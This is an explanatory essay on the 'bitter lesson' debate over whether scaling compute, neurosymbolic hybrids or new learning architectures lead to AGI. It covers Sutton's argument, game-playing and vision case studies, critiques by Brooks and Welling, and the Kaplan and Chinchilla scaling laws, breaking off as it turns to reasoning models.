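# Scaling compute, symbolic methods and new architectures as routes to AGI: the bitter lesson debate

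## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do or learn almost any cognitive task a person can. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Some expect to get there by scaling up today's methods, with bigger neural networks, more data and, above all, more computation. Others want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, an older kind of AI that follows explicit rules. Still others think the field needs a learning system with an entirely different design.

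The dispute takes its name from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. People on several sides now quote the essay, including some whose conclusions Sutton rejects. The dispute also matters for regulation, because some laws attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and such a threshold works only as well as computation predicts capability.

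### The machinery

Suppose a train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?

*Symbolic AI* handles the question with explicit symbols and rules. A programmer writes down that an hour has 60 minutes and that surplus minutes carry over into the hour, and the program applies those rules to get 16:15. It will get every other journey right too, and anybody who can read the code can see why. But if a passenger types "I'm on the twenty to three and it's a bit over an hour and a half", the program can't answer until somebody writes more rules. Human language needs an enormous number of them, and symbolic systems struggle with it, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

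A *neural network* consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of different strengths, with no programmed rule about hours. Engineers feed it thousands of journeys with the correct arrival times, and after each wrong answer the training procedure shifts the strengths slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. These adjustable strengths are called *parameters*, and a big modern model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Whatever the network learns about clocks is stored in the combined pattern of its parameters, where nobody can easily read it. The network may also go wrong on journeys unlike any in its training data, such as one that runs past midnight.

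The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is an architecture, meaning a fixed plan of how the parts of a network connect. Its central operation, attention, calculates how relevant other words in a text are to each word. The network can therefore connect "arrive" with both "14:40" and "95 minutes", even if a paragraph of unrelated text separates them. The design also suits chips that do many calculations at once, which is much of the reason engineers could make it so large.

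A *large language model* is a very large neural network, nearly always a transformer, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The train arrives at", a good model puts most of its probability on the tokens that spell 16:15. Engineers train the model in stages. During *pretraining*, it repeatedly predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make its predictions more accurate. Much of this text comes from the internet, and it includes timetables and arithmetic homework.

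In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes afterwards for language models, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It attempts the train problem many times, a checker rewards the attempts that end in 16:15, and training makes whatever led to them more likely. This requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no one has to write out a worked solution.

*Inference* is the use of the finished model, as when a passenger asks a question and the model answers. The model's parameters stay fixed during inference, which matters a good deal to Sutton. Training and inference both require arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total used to make the model. Inference compute is the amount used on a question or task, so a model that writes a page of working before it answers "16:15" uses more than one that answers straight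 away.

A system can also combine rules and learning. A language model could turn the passenger's rambling sentence into a line of Python code, pass the code to an ordinary computer to run, and put the result back into English. This is called a *neurosymbolic system*, or hybrid, and the Program-Aided Language project works this way.

### What would count as AGI

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the competing definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: everything computable, everything a human can do, or only the things that matter.

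OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems using the kind of test batteries that psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100% is AGI.

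The computer scientist François Chollet is among those who define intelligence by the ability to learn. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Under this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent.

Judgments about real systems vary with the standard used. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved novel tasks across mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of AGI in it, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is one of several papers to trace the argument that followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the models that researchers tested in 2025 do not meet the well-educated-adult standard, which requires a system to match such an adult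 across the whole range of abilities. Those models had a great deal of book knowledge but serious deficits, notably in storing long-term memories.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the term "AGI". They argue that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, loses to programs that are no longer hard to write, and they say people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these. The exchange seems to matter little for anyone trying to build AGI.

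Definitions of AGI also differ on whether they measure the ability to do work or the ability to learn. A model that did every office job superbly and on its own, but retained nothing from one day to the next, would count as AGI under OpenAI's definition. It might do very badly by Chollet's measure. Two people could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree on whether scaling had reached AGI, so part of the dispute is about how to define AGI.

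### The case for scale

People who argue for scale tend to slide between a forecast, a claim about history and a piece of advice.

The scaling hypothesis is the forecast that enlarging present methods is enough to reach AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of its firmest supporters. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that he had believed the same thing since 2017, when he wrote it up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Even this very pure version of the hypothesis is not about compute alone. It holds that clever new techniques matter little compared with a handful of ingredients: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps producing gains as everything grows, and numerical adjustments that keep the process stable.

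Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to wars and corporate turmoil, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

The historical claim is that more compute has been the main driver of progress so far. Researchers can in principle test it against the record, and it could be true even if the forecast is false. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to think the historical claim is true and the forecast false. He has called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and the years after an age of research. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he expects that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they can do.

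The advice is that researchers should not build human knowledge into their systems. A person can accept the history and ignore the advice. Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, and it still plays better on a faster computer. (The example hurts Sutton less than it might seem to, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends. The other is learning.)

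Sutton accepts the history and gives the advice, but he rejects the forecast, at least where "present methods" means language models. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that language models are the wrong place to start. A few months later, Amodei told Patel that his own hypothesis was "basically the same" as the bitter lesson.

### The case against

The critics' claims also differ in strength. Some critics say that neural networks alone cannot reach AGI, however large they get. Others say only that hybrids of neural and symbolic methods would get there with fewer resources. These claims need different evidence, and results that support the weaker one are easily mistaken for support for the stronger one.

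Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher who did her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. Her hybrid needs a tenth of that, and with a hundredth it reaches 92%. The result is not evidence that pure networks cannot do the task, since by her own account they reach 99% with enough examples.

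Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes closer to claiming impossibility. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he objected that all current approaches train large feedforward circuits, in which calculation runs one way from input to output. He said such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that the representations have gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. His objection to the circuits' size is still partly about cost.

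A separate complaint, which gives no support to hybrids, is that language models are the wrong kind of learner. Sutton told Patel that they mimic what people would say and have no goal of their own, whereas an intelligent system tries things and learns from what happens. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he added that the models' weights never change once they are in use. A neural network that kept learning from its own experience would meet all of these objections without any hand-written rules. Sutton also thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", so he fits neither side of a dispute between scaling and hybrids.

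LeCun does not fit either. While chief AI scientist at Meta, he called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. With Goldfeder and colleagues, he favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input, together with a world model, an internal representation that predicts how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Sutton also wants a different learner, but one built around goals and rewards rather than prediction.

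Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is the best-known advocate of hybrids and thinks events are now proving him right. Chollet matters here mainly for his measure of intelligence, which gives anyone who adopts it a reason to be unimpressed by skills that took trillions of words to acquire. Some researchers decline to pick a side. "I'm a magpie," the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American, meaning that she will use anything that makes her robots better.

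### What researchers expected in early 2025

Critics of scaling often cite a poll in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The panel of 24 researchers who wrote the report had polled the society's wider community. AAAI (2025) counted 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

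Journalists then changed the question. Live Science narrowed it to scaling up large language models. Scientific American asked whether neural networks alone would be enough, and added that most respondents wanted substantial use of symbolic AI. But a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect a better learning algorithm for neural networks to lead to AGI, which is roughly Sutton's position.

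The symbolic finding came from a different question, about human-level reasoning. Of those who answered it, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic. Respondents chose which topics to answer on, and only slightly over 55% took the reasoning questions, so that majority is roughly 160 people. For the same reason, the 76% may rest on fewer than 475 answers.

A researcher can also doubt scaling and still expect AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of the researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. Tech Brew described AGI as a system that *performs* at least as well as humans at most tasks, whereas Live Science, covering the AAAI poll, had described it as one that *learns* at least as well as humans.

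The AAAI figure is also old by the field's standards. Its respondents answered before any of the 2026 results existed. According to Live Science, some of them saw signs of a stall, including that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. GPT-5 had been released by October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it in *A Definition of AGI*.

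## What does the bitter lesson say, and does the history support it?

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He thinks most AI researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were fixed. With a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and the assumption does little harm over a single project. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys almost three times as much computation at the end of a three-year project as at the start. After twenty years it buys about a thousand times as much, and a program designed around the old computer may not be able to make good use of the increase.

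He then makes four observations about the history of the field. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term. In the long run, progress from this approach levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. Search means working through possible actions and their consequences. Both methods can use almost any amount of computation, since a chess program can always look further ahead or play another million practice games.

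Sutton admits that knowledge and computation need not conflict. He thinks they do in practice, because researchers have limited time and get attached to one approach, and because hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's advice goes further than the history he describes. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can discover things, and he objects to systems that "contain what we have discovered", including knowledge about space, objects and symmetries. But a team that needs a working product in two years has a good reason to build in such knowledge, since Sutton himself says it helps in the short term.

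### Deep Blue

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He credits "massive, deep search".

Deep Blue's search was massive, with 480 special chips examining about 200 million positions a second, according to its chip designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. But no chess program can search to the end of most games. It has to stop and estimate who is winning, and Deep Blue's evaluation function, which made this estimate, contained a lot of human knowledge. Hsu suspected that speed alone would not be enough. Deep Thought, the machine's predecessor, had played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to find and exploit a computer's weaknesses. So Hsu set out to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the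 chip, along with extra terms for every known weakness of computer players.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, counts roughly 8,000 features in Deep Blue's finished evaluation function. One concerned a rook stuck behind a pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon move out of the way, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems right.

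It is less clear which half contributed more. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed fifty years of steady progress in computer chess most directly to faster hardware, which supports Sutton's view. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credited hardware too, but also better understanding of the problems and new algorithms. A rematch with most of the 8,000 features switched off would have helped to settle the question, but IBM retired Deep Blue.

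### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The evidence from Go is much better, because Google DeepMind built a series of programs and took out some human knowledge each time.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its programmers also gave it hand-made descriptions of each position, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used neither the human games nor these descriptions. It started with random moves and learned entirely from self-play, though DeepMind still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. AlphaZero stopped using this symmetry, which chess lacks, and the same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero (2019) planned without being given the rules, using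 a model it had learned of what would follow from each move.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Board symmetry | Rules used for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | No |

Each program was at least as strong as the one before, but DeepMind also improved the algorithms along the way, so the sequence alone does not prove that dropping the knowledge helped. DeepMind came closer to showing this when it trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games and compared it with the self-taught version. The human-trained network was better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training, which fits Sutton's second, third and fourth observations.

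A writer for the economics site Econlib calls game-playing AI "a clean natural experiment" in Sutton's favour. It is clean partly because games make it easy to do without human knowledge. A Go program can generate as many practice games as it has computation for, and every game has an undisputed winner. Medical researchers can't generate data about a disease this way. The computational linguist Anna Rogers points out in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that data from games is free and uniform in quality, whereas somebody has to write a text before a machine can learn from it.

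### Stockfish

AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, which then used a hand-written evaluation function, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish later changed, and programs like AlphaZero did not come to dominate chess as a strict reader of Sutton might have expected.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to estimate who is winning, and kept the tree search. They had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, made by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, a typical chess move changes only part of the network's calculation, so an ordinary processor can update the estimate very quickly. In a 60,000-game test against the old version, the new one won 24,193 games and lost 8,543. It scored 63% of the points, a gain of about 93 on the Elo scale used for chess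 ratings.

Not long afterwards, in August 2023, the developers deleted the old evaluation function, which many experts had built over many years. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, a forum copy of the project's documentation. A player that far behind scores about 19% of the available points. Deep Blue was never tested this way, with the search kept and the human chess knowledge replaced by learning, and here the learned version was much stronger. Some of the later training data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which supplied billions of positions according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

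Stockfish supports the bitter lesson's account of history better than its advice against building in human knowledge. The program's search is general in outline, but its developers have tuned it to chess for years. The 2026 version, released six years after Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives the network new "threat inputs", hand-designed features that encode which pieces are under attack. The developers credit these with more accurate evaluations and say the program continues to dominate engine tournaments.

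Even this differs somewhat from the old way of working, because people propose the ideas but use a great deal of computation to choose between them. The developers keep a change only if it wins enough test games, and their testing system can use tens of thousands of processor cores, as Neowin's *Stockfish 16 gets an even higher Elo rating* reported.

### Speech and vision

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that did much more computation and were based on hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen states and use recordings to estimate the probability of each sound and each step between states. Sutton says the statistical methods won.

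Statistical methods came to dominate speech recognition over the following decades, and deep learning later pushed the same trend further. The result of the competition itself was less clear. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met DARPA's target in 1976, borrowed its basic representation from an earlier Markov-model system, but it searched through a network of permitted sentences that its designers had compiled from a grammar and a pronunciation dictionary. It looks more like another Deep Blue than a clear win for statistics. The later history supports Sutton's argument. Its best-known summary is a joke by Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, that the speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. Rogers (2026) quotes it in a talk on the bitter lesson.

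Computer vision is a harder case for the bitter lesson. Early researchers wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features. Sutton says the field has discarded all of this, and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The word "only" may be too strong.

In a plain neural network that processes pictures 200 pixels wide and 200 high, each unit of the first layer connects to all 40,000 pixels and has 40,000 connection strengths to learn. If a unit learns to detect a vertical edge in the top left corner, that doesn't help the network detect one at the bottom right. A convolutional layer uses a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, and slides it across the whole picture. The filter has only nine strengths to learn, and once it learns to detect a pattern, it can detect that pattern anywhere in the picture.

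This is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions over others. The assumption here is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. With it, a network needs far fewer parameters and examples, which helped engineers train networks on more than a million photographs with the chips of 2012. Such networks began to win the main image-recognition contest that year. All the DeepMind game programs in the table also used convolution.

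Convolution, a human insight about space, helped learning to scale. It is also an insight about symmetry, which Sutton lists among the things to leave out. He can reply that convolution builds in very little knowledge, and that the network still has to discover cats and faces for itself. That seems fair, but then his advice becomes "build in very little", and researchers still have to judge how much knowledge to include.

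Later results support him more. In 2020 Google researchers cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about space than a convolutional network. Trained on about 1.3 million pictures, this vision transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. Trained on 300 million, it did better, and it needed only a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Transformers can also learn from data the symmetry they lack by design. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), they have ended up respecting symmetries more closely than some networks with the symmetry built in.

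Convolution therefore seems to work as a substitute for data. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Sutskever's remark that most methods which stop helping at scale are "extra training data in disguise". This fits Sutton's second observation and much of his third, but it does not show that convolution held back progress. In 2023, a DeepMind team found that convolutional networks performed about as well as vision transformers when given similar training budgets.

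### Brooks and Welling reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He mainly argued that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity, which now goes into designing networks, choosing how to train them, and collecting and labelling examples. He cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. A programmer could build that ability in, or a team could collect and label enough pictures for a network to learn it, and Brooks counts both as putting in human knowledge.

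Building in knowledge about stop signs helps a system only with stop signs, while a better learning method can help across many domains. The transformer, for example, now handles text, pictures and proteins. Sutton wanted researchers to apply their ingenuity to learning methods. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that knowledge *about* a domain matters less as computation grows, but think a system still gains from *specialising* in one. On their view, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still work better if it does nothing else.

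Brooks also predicted that making a network learn what convolution provides would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". He was right that something had to make up for the missing assumption, since the vision transformer needed far more images, but the computation did not increase as he predicted.

Brooks's objection about energy has held up better. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He added that Moore's law was slowing, with some chip designers reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was going from one year to twenty. This directly challenges Sutton's first premise. Nielsen has the best reply. He agrees that the trend will weaken, but guesses that computation per unit of cost may still improve a millionfold over a few decades, through specialised chips and stacking circuits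 in three dimensions. He also expected organisations to become willing to spend far more on training. They have, but spending can't keep growing for as long as prices can keep falling, and Sutton's argument depends on falling prices.

Brooks and Max Welling both raise the issue of data. Brooks complained that machines need up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful. Part of the explanation is that people get more data than it seems. *Headroom for AI development*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, estimates that by the age of 31 a person has taken in the equivalent of about a trillion tokens through all the senses. On that estimate, people learn only about ten times as efficiently as language models of GPT-4's class. Evolution has also shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. That explains some of the gap, but it is awkward for anyone who wants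 AI systems to start with nothing built in.

Welling was a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam and a vice president at the chip company Qualcomm in 2019. In an essay that spring, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, he agreed with much of what Sutton said but thought Sutton had neglected data. A system can do without many human assumptions if it has enough data, but has to rely on them when data is scarce. This is standard statistics, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) likewise states that the inductive bias has to be stronger when the sample is smaller and the problem harder.

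Sutton's best answer is that a shortage of data is often temporary. A program can make its own data by practising, as AlphaZero did, or it can learn from plentiful data of one kind before turning to scarce data of another. This answer is weakest in the physical sciences, where a single example may require an expensive experiment or a long calculation and where some human knowledge is exact. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that certain problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende added that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Rezende's version is probably a better rule than Sutton's for deciding what to build in.

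### Could the lesson turn out to be wrong?

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen asks whether that means 5 years, 20 or 100. A hybrid that has led its field for ten years doesn't refute the claim, since a defender can always say that a general method will eventually overtake it. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method, on the computers of 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. If so, someone who followed Sutton's advice on chess in 1997 would have lost for two decades before the advice proved right.

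The word "general" is just as ambiguous. Convolution was an idea about images in the 1980s and came to be counted as a general method only after it succeeded. Sutton also counts tree search as general, although it is symbolic. If every structure that works is reclassified as a general method, no successful structure can count as evidence against the lesson. Rogers finds a similar loophole in the term "human knowledge", because Sutton's essay covers the knowledge that researchers put into the program but leaves out the knowledge that other people put into the training data.

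The choice of cases matters too. Nielsen points out that pocket calculators run on classic symbolic methods, and that better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have improved the factoring of large numbers far more than Moore's law has. Excluding these cases as not AI would be circular if "AI" just means the problems on which hand-written rules did badly.

A version of the lesson that could fail would need its terms fixed beforehand. Pick a task and build two systems that differ in one named piece of human knowledge about it. Train both with increasing amounts of computation *C*, and let each use whatever data it can gather or generate within its budget. Then calculate

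*R*(*C*) = error without the knowledge ÷ error with it.

The knowledge is helping when *R* is above 1. The lesson predicts that *R* starts above 1 and falls below 1 as *C* grows, before *C* reaches some agreed limit, say a thousand times the starting budget. If *R* levels off above 1, the lesson is wrong about that task. To stop people relabelling the winner, a component should count as general only if it had worked in several unrelated fields, without much change, before the test began.

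AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network passes this test against a matching network trained on human games. Convolution looks closer to a tie, with *R* ending up near 1. Stockfish's threat inputs are too new to judge, and it isn't yet clear whether a bigger network will make them useless, as the first network did to the old evaluation function.

The bitter lesson is now being tested in chemistry, where researchers train networks to predict the forces between atoms. They know that rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and they can either build that in or let the network learn it. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) lists the choice between built-in physics and scale as unresolved. In computer vision, according to the blog post *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the researcher Vincent Sitzmann expects learned representations to replace even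 the explicit geometry of a camera's position and direction. That geometry is exact and centuries old. If the best vision systems still have it built in after another thousandfold increase in computation, Sutton's advice will have failed in one of the fields he chose as examples.

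## How much does more compute buy?

Sutton's essay gives no figures for how much a system improves with ten times the computation. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already started to measure something close to this, the improvement from more data. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields the error followed a *power law*, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage.

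The improvement was steady but slow. In translation, doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%. Halving the error at that rate takes roughly 225 times as much data, while theory had suggested that four times would be enough. Better network designs gave a one-off reduction in error but did not change the slope of the curve, so further gains took as much extra data as they did with other designs.

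Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did similar work on transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured each model's *loss* on text it had not seen before. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0, while one that typically gives the right token a one-in-seven chance has a loss of about 1.95.

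Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and ten times the compute, used optimally, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth moved the loss by only a few percent. They saw no sign of the trends flattening, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

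A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but they didn't (*The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020). GPT-3 could also learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis.

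Gwern also suggested why size might produce new abilities. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to store a method for addition, so a small network with little data memorises. The internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough text and training, the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn to add. This explanation is plausible, but it was a conjecture, and the inference from a falling loss to AGI rested mostly on one impressive model.

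### A formula for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mainly to make models bigger. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the data. Most developers did something like this, and trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens each.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues was mistaken. They based this on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind. Kaplan and colleagues had erred partly because they used one fixed schedule for how quickly the parameter adjustments shrink during training, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla,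 a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

They also fitted a formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, while *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

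Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. The first row below is Chinchilla, and the other rows use the extra compute to increase model size and data by the same factor.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
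| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase takes 0.07 off the loss and the second takes 0.05.

The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, the same example gives about 1.97 and then 1.92. The new fit also agrees with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the old one implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio also holds despite other errors.

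Revising the constants in the Chinchilla scaling law would make little difference for a model of Chinchilla's size, but it raises *E*, the predicted loss that no amount of scaling can remove, from 1.69 to 1.82. The loss that further scaling could still remove from Chinchilla falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is a concern for anyone extrapolating the curve a long way.

The 20 to 1 ratio also minimizes only the cost of training a model to a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more data than this ratio calls for, because small models cost less to run.

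### Why a small fall can matter

Using ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, which raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. These small gains multiply along a text, so the better model gives a 100-token passage more than a thousand times as much probability.

The average loss also doesn't show where the improvement happens. Most tokens in a worked answer to the train problem are easy, and only a few depend on carrying the minutes into the hour correctly. A model that learns to do this has only slightly lower loss but is much more likely to answer correctly. Long tasks magnify such differences. If every step has to be right, a model with 90% accuracy per step has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps, while one with 99% accuracy has an 82% chance.

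In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, found in large models but not small ones. They listed 137, according to *Emergence* (2025). If such abilities really appear without warning, a smooth loss curve doesn't help much in forecasting them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If only fully correct answers count, the models score 3%, 33% and 77%, which looks like a sudden leap. Scoring each digit separately makes the leap disappear. Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small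 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* rests on narrower evidence than its title suggests. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that changing the scoring metric removed the jumps for three tasks in one family of models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a direct test on two multiple-choice exams, using continuous scores such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold.

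Schaeffer's argument that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden probably explains many of the jumps in model ability. It is less reassuring for forecasters, because a person who needs a five-digit sum needs every digit to be right. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but researchers still have to test which tasks a model with that loss can do.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

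Until about 2023, companies mainly scaled up pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a *reasoning model* trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers could then also scale the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference.

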